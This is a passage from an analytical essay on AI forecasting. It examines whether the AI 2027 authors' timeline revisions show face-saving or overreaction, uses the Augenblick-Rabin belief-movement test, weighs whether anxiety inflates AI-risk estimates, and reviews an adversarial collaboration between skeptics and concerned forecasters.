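| Kokotajlo, superhuman AI researcher | end of 2028 (August 2026); 2027 (November) |

The critics were right about 2025, when both forecasters moved their AGI dates later at every revision. Kokotajlo's date moved about two and a half years later in the nine months to January 2026, about three times as much as the passage of time could explain. Since then, both have moved their dates earlier.

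The earlier history does not look like postponement either, since the dates moved closer. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's forecasts implied a median of about 2070 in 2018, 2050 in early 2020 and 2027 by the end of 2022. Lifland's median was 2060 in 2021, when he was discounting short timelines because he thought people in AI safety were biased toward them, or selected for them. A year later he wrote that he had badly underestimated progress on two benchmarks, MATH and MMLU, and moved to 2050. This is a rare case of someone adjusting his own forecast for a suspected bias and recording what followed, though it doesn't prove that the discount was the mistake.

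### The reasons they gave

In August 2025 Kokotajlo said he broadly agreed with Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher who had lengthened his own timelines. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt argued that OpenAI had probably not built GPT-5 on a much better base model. He also calculated that if time horizons kept doubling every 170 days, AI would be able to complete month-long tasks with 80% reliability in four years. Lifland attributed his revision that summer to corrections to the group's forecasting model and to "downlift", by which he presumably meant METR's finding that AI had slowed experienced programmers down.

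The authors then rebuilt the model. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), published on 31 December, forecast the full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old version had. Much of the change came from assuming that AI would speed up AI research less before that point. Since this was a new assumption rather than new evidence, a suspicious reader could say that the authors had found a respectable way to postpone the date. But three months later they put new data into the same model and got earlier dates.

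AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) is subtitled "We told you we'd be updating in both directions!" New models had kept METR's time horizon growing fast, and Kokotajlo cut his estimate of its doubling time from 5.5 months to 4. He also reduced the 80% time horizon he thought an Automated Coder would need from three years to one, because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. Going from one year to three takes about 1.6 doublings, or six months at the new rate, so at least a third of his revision may have come from this judgment. Nobody can check the required horizon against a benchmark, and a biased forecaster would find it the easiest number to adjust.

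In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier. They had added a forecasting method based on uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up programmers. Kokotajlo estimated the uplift at 2. He thought that the part above 1 was doubling every five months and would have to grow from 1 to 19 for an Automated Coder. That takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives May 2028. Methods based on revenue and on time horizons produced similar dates when he used his own estimates in them.

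The agreement between methods made Kokotajlo somewhat more confident, but the same person had chosen all the inputs. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* acknowledges that the authors may have been "subconsciously biased to confirm our existing views" when they chose them. They tried to choose the inputs before looking at the results, though Lifland had already seen some. They also announced that their forecasts would from then on assume that AI develops as fast as is technically feasible. Only some of them had assumed this before, so part of the change between April and August may come from the new assumption.

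The largest revision came in November. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, expect a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development much. They also give a 35% to 65% chance, depending on the author, that AGI as they define it will arrive before 2028. Their main reason was the METR investigation of Anthropic that Patel also cites. According to 凤凰网's *前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), a Chinese news report, METR estimated that a composite of benchmark scores for the company's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before. The 95% interval was 1.5 to 2.8, and different assumptions about the difficulty of the questions gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the extra speed by October 2026. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, AI's contribution would make progress about 1.7 times as fast as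 before.

That was five months ahead of *AI 2027*. In August, the chance of an acceleration this large by November was below 4% even in Kokotajlo's version of the model, the most aggressive of the three. The authors say the model was wrong and they could not work out why.

### Marking their own homework

In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) published *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, which compared the scenario with what had happened. They scored each quantity by how fast it had changed relative to the scenario, so a score of 50% means that a change expected to take six months would take a year. Overall, progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. If that continued, the scenario's 2027 events would fall between late 2027 and mid-2029.

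Their worst misses included SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing software problems. They predicted that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but it reached only 74.5%. OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion about four months later than predicted, but its annualized revenue was about $20 billion, above their prediction of $18 billion. Coding time horizons grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of their 2025 model, but at only 0.66 times the pace of the curve in a graph they had circulated. That curve, which they admitted contained an error, showed much faster progress than their model implied.

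By July their preliminary figure had risen to about 75%, and in August they gave a range of 70% to 90%. These figures are not strictly comparable with February's, because the August grading dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, on which the authors had done badly. It also added new failures, such as the scenario's prediction that China's government would bring the country's AI projects together in mid-2026, which the authors concluded hadn't happened. They said their biggest predictive error was about public attention to AI, though they suspected they had picked a poor measure of it.

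Since the authors chose what to grade and how to average it, outside checks are stronger evidence. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) uses data from OpenAI and Google on how their own staff use AI. The tasks AI could complete with 80% success in the scenario were over 100 times as long as those it was completing inside the two companies. This is hard to reconcile with a score of 1.04, but the two comparisons measure different things. METR's tasks are self-contained with clear goals, while work inside a company is messier. The scenario's authors were about right on METR's benchmark but may have been far too optimistic about what doing well on it would mean in practice.

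### What is left of the accusation

The accusers' most distinctive prediction, that the dates only move later, has failed. Suppose face-saving forecasters move a date earlier in 10% of their revisions, and honest forecasters do so in 50%. A single move to an earlier date would then lower a 30% suspicion of face-saving to about 8%. The April, August and November revisions all moved the date earlier, but they are weaker evidence than three independent tests because they all followed from the same run of fast progress. The authors also cited evidence for their changes and publicly graded their predictions, including the ones they got wrong.

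A weaker complaint is still justified. The authors' forecasts depend on several judgments that nobody else can check, and the condition they now attach lets them excuse a wrong forecast. If 2027 ends without a superhuman AI researcher, and companies or governments have slowed development somewhat, the authors can say the condition wasn't met. They could prevent this by stating now how much slowing would count as "substantial".

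### Or do they overreact?

Some critics now think the AI 2027 authors changed their forecasts too much and too quickly. In *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, subtitled "people are updating too quickly", Tadepalli (2026), who had first largely endorsed METR's findings, argues that they concern only the automation of AI research. Many people with long timelines accept that AI may soon do AI research but expect it to take much longer to master fields where data are hard to collect, and METR's report gives them no reason to change that expectation. Tadepalli also suspects that Anthropic sped up partly because it had more computing power for experiments. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, makes a similar distinction, reporting a strong update toward the early automation of AI research but only a moderate one toward an intelligence explosion.

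Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50% and worries that some people are overreacting. But he thinks many of the November revisions should have come months earlier, since METR had mostly confirmed what the companies were already saying. The same person can make both mistakes, by ignoring a series of reports and then overreacting to the next one.

Economists have found a measure of how much a rational person should change their mind in total, which would help test either charge.

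### Movement and uncertainty

In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating*, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) start from the idea that people who keep changing their minds should be learning something and so becoming more certain. They measure a person's movement by squaring each change in the probability and adding up the squares, so a revision from 40% to 60% adds 0.2² = 0.04. They measure uncertainty as p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at a probability of 50%, 0.09 at 90%, and zero when the person is sure either way. For a rational person, the expected movement equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

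To prove this, let p be today's probability and q tomorrow's, which isn't known yet. By the martingale property, the average of q is p. The expected movement, which is the average of (q − p)², is therefore the average of q² minus p². The expected fall in uncertainty is p(1 − p) minus the average of q(1 − q). Since q averages p, the unsquared terms cancel, again leaving the average of q² minus p². Expected movement therefore equals the expected fall in uncertainty at every step, and so over any number of steps. If the question eventually resolves, uncertainty ends at zero, so the expected movement over the whole period equals the initial uncertainty, p(1 − p).

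Augenblick and Rabin illustrate this with two fair coins, tossed one after the other. You start with a 25% probability that both will land heads, so your uncertainty is 1/4 × 3/4 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, you drop to 0% and stay there, for a movement of (1/4)² = 1/16. If it lands heads, you rise to 50%, and the second coin takes you to 100% or 0%. Either way, the total movement is (1/4)² + (1/2)² = 5/16. The first coin is equally likely to land heads or tails, so the average movement is 3/16, which equals your initial uncertainty.

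Suppose an excitable person jumps to 80% when the first coin lands heads. Their movement is 0.55² + 0.2² = 0.34 if the second coin is also heads, and 0.55² + 0.8² = 0.94 if it is tails. Including the cases where the first coin lands tails, the average is about 0.35, nearly twice the correct 0.19. A stubborn person who rises only to 30% averages slightly less than the correct amount. So too much movement suggests overreaction and too little suggests sluggishness, and the tester doesn't need to know how good the evidence was.

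The result concerns averages, so one person's record on one question is weak evidence of irrationality unless it is extreme. A rational person who starts at 50% has an expected movement of 0.25. If their movement had more than a 5% chance of exceeding 5, the average would be above 0.25, so a movement greater than 5 is good evidence that someone is not rational. A more careful argument lowers the limit to 2.69. For tests that combine many questions, Augenblick and Rabin suggest a total movement of at least 3 as a rule of thumb, which is equivalent to 300 revisions of 10 percentage points each.

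### What the test found in other forecasters

Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People who revised a lot on one event tended to do so on others, so this looks like a lasting trait and a true bias. It could come from overreacting to the latest news or from forgetting what earlier evidence implied. Prices on a large sports-betting market showed almost no excess movement once the researchers removed very rapid changes that were probably trading noise.

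Later work suggests that whether people overreact depends on how strong the evidence is. *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals* (Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler, 2021) reports an experiment that gave 500 people clues about which of two equally likely states was true, and told them how reliable each clue was. People overreacted to clues that were right less than 60% of the time, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and underreacted to clues that were right more than two-thirds of the time. The switch came at about 64%, a likelihood ratio of 0.64 / 0.36, or about 1.8.

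The same pattern appeared where people had money at stake. In more than five million sports bets, and in options on the S&P 500 stock index, prices generally moved too much when the outcome was far off and the day's news was not very informative, and too little near the end, when news was more informative.

If AI forecasters resemble these people, they will probably overreact to each week's benchmark score and underreact to a very informative report. Whether the November revisions were too large therefore depends on how strong METR's evidence was, which Tadepalli and the *AI 2027* authors disagree about. An accuser who calls the revisions an overreaction is mostly restating a view about that evidence.

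### Why median dates won't do

The test works only on the probability of a fixed event, such as AGI arriving before 2030, so it can't be applied directly to Kokotajlo's AGI date, which went from 2028 to the end of 2030 and then back to about mid-2029. Probabilities run from 0 to 1, so a change of 0.3 is large for anyone. Dates have no such fixed range, and Augenblick and Rabin prove that when people report only their changing expectation of some quantity, any sequence of reports could be normal for a rational person, depending on how widely the possible outcomes are spread. In August 2026, Kokotajlo's middle 80% of probability for an Automated Coder ran from January 2027 to April 2030, while Lifland's ran from June 2027 to October 2070. A shift of a year and a half is nearly half of Kokotajlo's range but a very small part of Lifland's.

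Medians can also jump when beliefs have hardly changed. Suppose someone is sure that AGI will arrive in either 2030 or 2045, and gives 2030 a 49% chance. Their median is 2045. If they raise that chance to 51%, their median moves 15 years earlier, to 2030, but their movement on the question of whether AGI will arrive by 2030 is only 0.02² = 0.0004.

The authors' record contains one very short series that the test can use. In 2018 Kokotajlo gave a 30% chance that machines would match human intelligence by 2040, and in early 2020 he gave 40%. His movement was 0.1² = 0.01 and his uncertainty rose by 0.03, from 0.21 to 0.24, so the excess was 0.04. Anyone who goes from 30% to 40% gets the same result, and rational people often have reason to make that change, so the excess is no sign of a fault. The total movement is also 300 times smaller than the rule of thumb requires.

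His revision of November 2026 can't fail the test. In August he gave a 50% chance to a superhuman AI researcher before 2029. Suppose he now gives 80%. His movement is 0.3² = 0.09, and his uncertainty has also fallen by 0.09, from 0.25 to 0.16. The movement and the fall in uncertainty are equal for any revision that starts from exactly 50%, however rash. The next revision would be more informative. If he went back to 50% in 2027, he would have moved 0.18 in total and ended up no more certain than he began. To learn whether this is a habit, a researcher would need many such reversals, so the authors would have to publish probabilities for the same few dozen events every month.

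## Are the concerned driven by anxiety?

A record of revisions may show that someone overreacts to news about AI, but not why. One common explanation is that people who fear an AI catastrophe are simply anxious. In the post *How much do personal biases in risk assessment affect* (2023), Gordon Seidoh Worley offered a testable version of this explanation, guessing that concern about AI is highest among anxious people who distrust strangers and like to stay at home, and lowest among relaxed, trusting thrill seekers.

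Even if Worley is right about the pattern, it could have three causes. Anxiety may lead people to give high probabilities. Believing that the probability is high may make people anxious, which would be reasonable. Or anxious people may be more likely to take up the subject, and then judge the evidence as well as anyone else. Anxiety distorts the forecasts only in the first case, but accusers seldom say which case they mean.

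### What each cause would predict

Psychologists distinguish trait anxiety, a lasting tendency to feel anxious, from a passing mood. Neuroticism, one of the Big Five personality traits, is a similar tendency toward negative emotions. Trait scores stay fairly steady through adult life, so a high score is unlikely to result from reading about AI as an adult.

| | Anxiety raises estimates | High estimates cause anxiety | Anxious people take up the subject |
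|---|---|---|---|
| Personality tests | Anxious people give higher estimates in any group | Estimates go with current mood more than with lasting traits | People in the field are more anxious than outsiders |
| Order of events | Anxiety, then a high estimate | A high estimate, then anxiety | Anxiety, then interest, then an estimate |
| Unrelated dangers | Estimates are high for these too | Estimates are ordinary | Estimates are ordinary |
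| A calmer mood, with no news | The estimate falls | The estimate stays the same | The estimate stays the same |
| Good news about AI | The estimate falls too little | The estimate falls and the mood improves | The estimate falls as it should |

More than one of these could be true of the same person. Someone might become anxious because of a well-founded estimate, then raise the estimate because of the anxiety.

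There is a little evidence on whether people who worry about AI also worry about unrelated dangers. In the 2022 tournament, people who were more worried about AI tended to be more worried about pandemics and nuclear war, as you would expect if they were generally anxious. But the experts were no more worried than the superforecasters about natural dangers such as asteroids. Clearer Thinking, a website about reasoning, asked people about 16 possible problems with AI and found that those worried about one tended to worry about the others (the average correlation was 0.48). This could reflect general anxiety, but because all 16 questions were about AI, it could equally reflect a general dislike of AI.

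Some psychiatrists already regard AI as a cause of anxiety. The review *Artificial intelligence anxiety* defines the condition as fear and stress that arise when people feel unable to understand or control what AI may do. A patient with this condition might score high on a test of current anxiety and give a high probability of catastrophe, even if the anxiety did not affect that estimate.

### Valentine's test for January 2028

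Valentine co-founded the Center for Applied Rationality, which teaches reasoning skills, and has written one of the fullest versions of the charge, drawing on personal experience. In a user profile on LessWrong, a forum where many members worry about AI, Valentine describes having used the fear of the end of the world "like an addictive drug" until 2020.

In *Consider chilling out in 2028*, posted in June 2025, Valentine grants that AI is a real problem but suggests that the desperate tone of the discussion comes from distress that many people in the field suffered in infancy, before they had words or even a concept of other people. On this account, they can't recognize the pain as a memory, so they experience the world itself as horrifying. Talking to others who feel the same way brings some relief because it resembles being heard, but nobody is comforted, so they describe the danger in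 ever stronger terms. Valentine isn't committed to these details, but claims more broadly that predictions of doom spread partly because they are frightening, whether or not they are true.

Valentine compares the result to a Shepard tone, a repeating sound that seems to rise in pitch forever. If this is right, people will say in January 2028 that their predicted dates for AGI were a little early, but that it is coming very soon. Valentine asked LessWrong to reconsider its focus on doom if the situation then feels "basically like it does today", but admitted that this condition was not precisely defined.

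Several readers objected to the date. Oliver Habryka replied that most people he knew with fairly early forecasts thought 2032 to 2037 was the most likely period, so an uneventful 2028 would not surprise them. Another reader had two theories, one in which AI leads to doom and one in which it fizzles out. Many of the same predictions for the next few years followed from both, so an uneventful 2028 would be about equally likely under either. Valentine accepted that the date was a poor choice, but still wanted to know what people would see by 2028 if distress was causing the alarm.

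One reader found the theory too much like Bulverism. Valentine replied that the aim was to agree in advance on signs that would show whether the theory was true. Agreeing on such signs would answer the objection, but the post doesn't supply any.

Another reader thought the evidence was already available. This reader believed that the date of AGI has more emotional appeal than strategic importance, while the reverse is true of research into the inner workings of AI models. People moved by emotion would therefore spend too much time discussing dates, and the reader had the impression that most people in AI safety do. This is a good idea for a test, but the result depends on how much attention dates deserve, and people disagree about that.

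As of December 2026, the test has 13 months left and is becoming harder to apply. Since June 2025, AI has won gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad and, as Patel noted when he changed his forecast, solved a Millennium Prize Problem. People who have become more alarmed can point to these advances, while Valentine can say that his theory predicted more alarm anyway. The situation already feels quite different from June 2025, so Valentine's condition will probably not be met and no one will have to reconsider their view.

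A period of disappointing progress is more informative, because the evidence then favors later dates while the supposed distress would favor earlier ones. The *AI 2027* forecasters were moving their dates later during 2025. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, commented under Valentine's post that it had been "really nice, psychologically" to have his timelines lengthen, which had not happened from 2020 to 2024. His mood apparently followed his forecast, as it should if high estimates cause anxiety, but this is only one person's remark.

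### A version that either side could lose

A better test would use each person's own expectations. Suppose that in January 2027, 50 people who have publicly warned of an AI catastrophe each give a probability that one will happen by 2100. They also forecast METR's time horizon for the end of the year, and say what their probability of catastrophe will be if AI falls short of that forecast. Someone at 20% might say 15%. Everyone also takes a standard test of trait anxiety.

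A year later, the participants who expected too much of AI give their probabilities again. If on average they lower them by about as much as they promised, Valentine should withdraw the charge. If they lower them by less than half as much, the participants should admit that they respond too little to good news. That result would show stubbornness but not anxiety, so to support the charge Valentine would also need to find that the more anxious participants fell further short of their promises.

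Other events during the year, such as a serious accident, might justify keeping a high estimate. The participants whose forecasts AI exceeded would have seen the same events, so the organizers could use their revisions for comparison. If AI exceeded everyone's forecast, nobody would have had this kind of good news, and the organizers would have to repeat the test the next year.

A different reader of Valentine's post suggested measuring how people feel, with a standard mood questionnaire or a smartwatch's heart-rate sensor. Researchers could then see whether people who take up a practice that improves their mental health also stop believing in the danger. People who choose to take up such a practice may be unusual, so it would be better to assign it at random. Suppose 200 concerned people want treatment for anxiety, and a randomly chosen half receive it first. If the treated group's average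 probability falls from 20% to 12% while the waiting group's stays at 20%, anxiety was raising the estimates. If the treated group feels much better but still says 20%, anxiety wasn't raising them.

### Experiments that frighten people

Psychologists have made people more afraid and then asked them about risks, though not risks from AI. In *Fear, anger, and risk* (2001), Jennifer Lerner and Dacher Keltner reported that fearful people made pessimistic estimates of risk and angry people made optimistic ones. They found this both in people who were generally fearful or angry and in people they had made feel that way for the study. Angry people's estimates were closer to those of happy people than to those of fearful people.

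After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Lerner and other researchers tried this on a nationally representative sample of 973 Americans aged 13 to 88. According to *Effects of Fear and Anger on Perceived Risks of Terrorism*, fear raised people's estimates of risk and the number of precautions they planned, and anger lowered both. Men gave less pessimistic estimates than women, and differences in emotion explained 60% to 80% of that gap. ScienceNOW's *Emotions Sway View of Terrorism Risk* (2003) reported that angry people also supported tougher policies.

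These experiments are the best support for the idea that anxiety could raise estimates of AI risk. Because the researchers induced the emotions, they could show that fear changes estimates, not just that the two are correlated. But anger lowered estimates of risk, and many people who warn about AI are angry with the companies building it. Anyone who calls the concerned "emotional" would therefore have to measure whether their fear or their anger is stronger.

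Lu, Efendić and Feldman, in *Associations of fear, anger, happiness, and hope with risk judgments*, repeated the first three of Lerner and Keltner's four studies with 780 Americans, leaving out the fourth, in which the researchers induced emotions. Participants took tests of trait fear and other emotions, then rated their chances of experiencing 23 events, such as a heart attack or a doubled income, compared with other people of their age and sex. More fearful people were less optimistic, with a correlation of −0.39. Controlling for anger and happiness cut the link by about half, so part of it may reflect general unhappiness. Some of the original findings did not hold up, and Peer Community in Registered Reports judged the replication's evidence to be mixed in *Mixed evidence for the Appraisal-Tendency Framework in explaining links between emotion*.

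### How much of the disagreement could fear explain?

Skeptics often put the probability of an AI catastrophe near 0.1%, and concerned people near 20% (one concerned group came down to that from 25% after long discussions with skeptics). In odds, 0.1% is 1 to 999 and 20% is 1 to 4, which differ by a factor of about 250. If a frightening film doubled a skeptic's odds, their probability would rise from 0.1% to 0.2%, and it would take about eight doublings to reach 20%.

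Lasting traits might have a larger effect than a film. Suppose that trait fear is as closely related to estimates of the chance of AI catastrophe as it was to optimism in the study by Lu and colleagues. Nobody has shown this, but the assumption allows a rough estimate of the effect's size. Suppose also that estimates follow a bell curve on a scale of log odds, with one person in six below 0.1% and one in six above 20%. The middle estimate is then about 1.6%. With a correlation of 0.39, people more fearful than five-sixths of the population would typically say 4.4%, and people less fearful than five-sixths would typically say 0.5%.

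That is a factor of about nine in the odds, which is substantial but far less than the factor of 250 between 0.1% and 20%. For fear alone to explain that gap, one person would typically have to be among the most fearful half percent of the population and the other among the least fearful half percent.

People's estimates of tiny probabilities may be more changeable than this calculation assumes. In the survey Karger described, a list of other unlikely events lowered the public's median estimate of the risk of extinction from AI to almost nothing. If a list can do that, fear might also greatly change the estimates of people who rarely think in probabilities. It would probably affect practiced forecasters less, but no one seems to have tested them.

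### Personality tests and attitudes to AI

Studies of the public and of students mostly find that neurotic people like AI somewhat less. *Nursing Students' Personality Traits and Their Attitude toward Artificial Intelligence* found that Saudi nursing students who scored high in neuroticism had more negative attitudes toward AI. *Personality, usage, and perceptions of AI in medical education* found that more neurotic medical students in China were slightly more concerned about data privacy and security. *Attitudes towards AI* describes earlier research in which more neurotic people found a humanlike robot eerier. None of these results is about the probability of a catastrophe, and someone can dislike AI in hospitals but still think extinction absurd.

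For *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey*, Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop (2024) surveyed about 125 alignment researchers, who try to make AI systems do what people intend. These researchers scored significantly higher than the general population in neuroticism, and by a wider margin than in any other trait on which they scored higher. Berg and his co-authors suggest that sensitivity to negative emotion may help attract people to AI safety.

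An earlier survey of about 1,500 effective altruists, reported in *EA Survey personality traits in the EA community*, points the other way. In 2018, men in the movement scored lower in neuroticism than other men of their age, by nearly 0.4 standard deviations among those in their twenties and thirties. Personality was only weakly related to which causes people favored. The survey highlights one link with long-term causes, which include AI risk: people who less often imagined themselves in someone else's place were more likely to favor them.

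The two surveys could both be right, because many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare rather than AI, the surveys were six years apart, and they used different personality tests. Both also relied on volunteers. But an accuser who cites the survey of alignment researchers also has to account for the survey of effective altruists.

Even a real difference of this size between groups would explain little. Under the assumptions above, if concerned people were 0.4 standard deviations more fearful than average, their typical estimate would rise only from 1.6% to about 2.4%.

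A commenter on the effective altruism survey wondered whether people had confused two effects. A movement's pressures can make its members anxious even while anxious people avoid joining it. Air-traffic control may be an example, since the job is stressful but anxiety-prone people tend to choose other careers. One of the people who ran the survey replied that anxious members might also be leaving, and that checking this would require testing the same people over several years and recording who left the movement.

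No study of the public, AI researchers or forecasters seems to have measured people's anxiety or neuroticism and also asked them for their probability of an AI catastrophe. Such a study would not be hard to run, because the tournaments already collect the probabilities and a short personality test takes a few minutes. Berg and colleagues have published their anonymized data, so anyone could now check whether the more neurotic alignment researchers were more likely to expect AGI within five years, though that wouldn't show whether they also thought AI was more dangerous.

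### Convinced but calm

Joe Carlsmith, who described how impressive AI systems make people predictably more worried, also gives some evidence against the charge that anxiety drives concern about AI. When someone first mentioned AI risk to him in 2013, he laughed and asked whether it was like the film *I, Robot*. He later took the argument seriously, but it didn't feel real. He could picture cities burned in a nuclear war, but not how an AI would kill him.

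As Carlsmith worked more on the subject, he met some people who were terrified or depressed about AI, and many who weren't. As far as he could tell, the calm ones accepted the argument but in their gut still expected life to go on as normal. They didn't seem to be consciously trying to protect their mental health. If fear had produced their estimates, they should have felt it before they made them.

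Carlsmith raised his 2021 estimate after realizing how frightened he would be once dangerous AI existed. He didn't need to be afraid at the time to make that revision, but he treated the fear he expected to feel as evidence. He may have been right to, since imagining that fear showed him that his numbers didn't match what he believed. Still, someone accusing him of bias could fairly say that emotion helped raise the estimate.

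Valentine's readers gave examples of the opposite kind. One had lived with an anxiety disorder since childhood and was not very worried about AI. Another claimed to be grimmer and more traumatized than most people on the forum, yet had much longer AI timelines than they did.

Such cases show that not all concerned people are anxious and that not all anxious people become concerned, but they are little evidence against the claim that anxiety raises estimates on average. With a correlation of 0.39, about 37% of the more anxious half of the population would still be in the less worried half, and about 37% of the more worried half would be in the calmer half. Valentine's readers and Carlsmith could therefore have met all these people even if anxiety does raise estimates. Carlsmith also didn't count the calm believers or give them a personality test, and people who found the subject very frightening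 may have left the field before he met them.

### What a correlation would leave open

One of Valentine's critics argued that the danger of building superintelligence doesn't depend on whether Geoffrey Hinton or Yoshua Bengio was held as a baby. Even if the missing study found that anxious people give AI catastrophe higher probabilities, it would show only that they disagree with calm people. It wouldn't show whether the anxious people are too pessimistic or the calm ones too complacent.

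In a study by Lu and colleagues, for example, participants compared their own chance of bad events, such as cancer or a car accident, with other people's. On a scale from −4 to 4, where zero meant the same chance, they put themselves an average of 1.28 points on the lucky side. They can't all have been luckier than people like themselves. Much of this optimism is probably the familiar tendency to think that bad things happen to someone else, though some of it may be accurate, because a few people at very high risk can leave most others below the average. Participants one standard deviation more fearful than average were about 0.4 points less optimistic, which still left them on the lucky side. They may well have been closer to the truth than the calm participants.

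To test whether anxious people are also wrong about AI, a researcher would need their anxiety scores and resolved forecasts. Suppose anxious forecasters give a group of alarming AI milestones an average probability of 60%, and calm forecasters give them 40%. If 40% of the milestones happen, the anxious group overestimated by 20 points. If 60% happen, the calm group underestimated by 20 points. In 2025 and 2026, AI reached many milestones sooner than most forecasters expected, so a trait that led people to predict faster progress would probably have made them more accurate.

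## Does each side refuse to listen? An adversarial collaboration and a test for motivated reasoning

Skeptics and concerned people accuse each other, in almost the same words, of refusing to listen. The milder accusation is that opponents have never properly engaged with the arguments. After superforecasters and AI experts failed to persuade each other in the 2022 tournament, Scott Alexander suggested that many participants "hadn't really encountered arguments about AI extinction before". A skeptic later complained that concerned people spend too much time "in silos that lack ideological diversity". The harsher accusation is that opponents know the arguments but don't want to accept them. That would be motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome.

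If opponents just haven't heard the arguments, a few weeks of explanation should bring the two sides closer. The Forecasting Research Institute tried this in 2023. The harsher accusation, that opponents believe what suits them, is more difficult to test, because people who reason honestly can also hear each other out and still disagree.

### Eight weeks of argument

In an adversarial collaboration, people who disagree work together to describe each other's positions fairly and agree in advance on what evidence should change their minds. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe one in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*. It ran through April and May 2023 with 11 skeptics and 11 concerned participants.

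The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two domain experts who had taken part in the 2022 tournament and had given extinction from AI by 2100 less than a 1% chance. The institute picked them because they explained their forecasts well and were good to work with. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the subject, and the institute expected them to put the risk above 10%. It began looking for them by asking staff at Open Philanthropy, which also paid for the project.

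Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. An existential catastrophe meant either human extinction or a collapse that, for at least a million years, kept the population below a million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year. The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century may be decisive, and questioned experts on AI risk from Google DeepMind, a British government research agency and Open Philanthropy. The two groups argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a video call with someone from the other group, and they had to summarize each other's views. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

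| Group | Median at start | Median at end | Mean at start | Mean at end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skeptics | 0.10% | 0.12% | 0.54% | 0.46% |
| Concerned | 25% | 20% | 28.4% | 23.8% |

The gap between the medians shrank from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, but the discussions don't seem to have caused most of this. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six did so because governments and the public had begun to take AI risk more seriously than they had expected. GPT-4 had just come out, and these three would have seen the reaction to it without talking to any skeptics. Only one of the six credited discussions on the forum. This person went from 65% to 55%, still far from skepticism, after giving more weight to futures in which AI takes over but does not wipe out humanity. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one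 corrected a typo.

Other adversarial collaborations have had mixed results too. In a survey reported in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, about 34% of scholars who had taken part in one said that they or their adversaries had shifted their beliefs, 24% said neither had, and 41% said it was complicated. Some of those scholars had run new studies together, while the AI forecasters mostly had only each other's arguments to go on, so we might expect the forecasters to change their minds less.

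### Had they understood each other?

At the end of the project, the institute asked participants for the three best arguments on each side. The skeptics wrote that many things would have to go wrong in a short time, that killing everyone is hard, and that the case for danger is mostly theoretical. The concerned participants listed much the same arguments for the skeptics' side. The skeptics also explained why concerned people think AI is hard to control and why competition makes companies careless.

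One mismatch was that skeptics were much more likely than concerned participants to name the need for caution about terrible outcomes, even unlikely ones, as one of the best arguments for concern. That argument is a good reason to take precautions against a 1% risk, but it isn't a reason to believe the risk is 20%. Some skeptics may have remembered the argument that made most sense to someone who already thought the risk was small.

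Rosenberg and colleagues conclude that misunderstanding is unlikely to be the main cause of the disagreement. This seems right for these 22 people, though the researchers themselves judged how well the summaries matched. A stricter test would be to remove the names, mix the summaries and ask skeptics to pick out the ones other skeptics wrote. The skeptics also had extra reading and sessions with experts, and they put in more than twice as many hours as the concerned group. The project is therefore better evidence that skeptics have heard the case for concern than that concerned people have heard the case for doubt.

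Selection effects also limit the result. The institute wanted collaborative people, and people who refuse to listen are unlikely to sign up for a project that requires them to listen for two months. We therefore can't use the project to estimate how common such people are on either side.

A critic might also worry about the funding, because Open Philanthropy was a major funder of work on AI risk and could have hoped the skeptics would be converted, though they were not. Its influence on the choice of concerned participants is a more serious issue, since another funder might have found people who argued differently.

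### What a crux is worth

Perhaps the two groups disagreed about 2100 because they expected different things to happen much sooner. To find out, the institute and the participants proposed about 250 cruxes, which are questions that will be settled soon and whose answers would change someone's view of the larger risk. They turned the most promising ones into forecasting questions, nearly all with a deadline in 2030. For each question, participants estimated the chance that the event would happen and what their probability of catastrophe would be if it did. The researchers then calculated what that probability should be if the event didn't happen.

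In one example, a concerned person puts the risk of catastrophe at 25% and gives a reassuring event a 20% chance. The person's estimate of the risk will fall to 6.2% if the event happens and rise to 29.7% if it doesn't. These numbers satisfy the martingale property, because 0.2 × 6.2% + 0.8 × 29.7% = 25%.

The value of a crux depends on how far it is likely to move the person. Rosenberg and colleagues measure a move from probability p to probability q as

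D(q, p) = q × log(q / p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q) / (1 − p)).

This is the improvement in score that someone should expect from forecasting q instead of p if q is right, where the score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to what actually happened. With logarithms to base 10, the fall to 6.2% counts as 0.0536 and the rise to 29.7% as 0.0025. Weighting these by their probabilities gives the value of the crux:

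0.2 × 0.0536 + 0.8 × 0.0025 ≈ 0.0127.

The best possible crux would be an oracle that revealed whether the catastrophe would happen. To someone who gives the catastrophe a 25% chance, the oracle would be worth 0.244, so the crux in the example is worth about 5% of an oracle. Most of the crux's value comes from its less likely outcome, which would change the person's mind much more than the likelier one.

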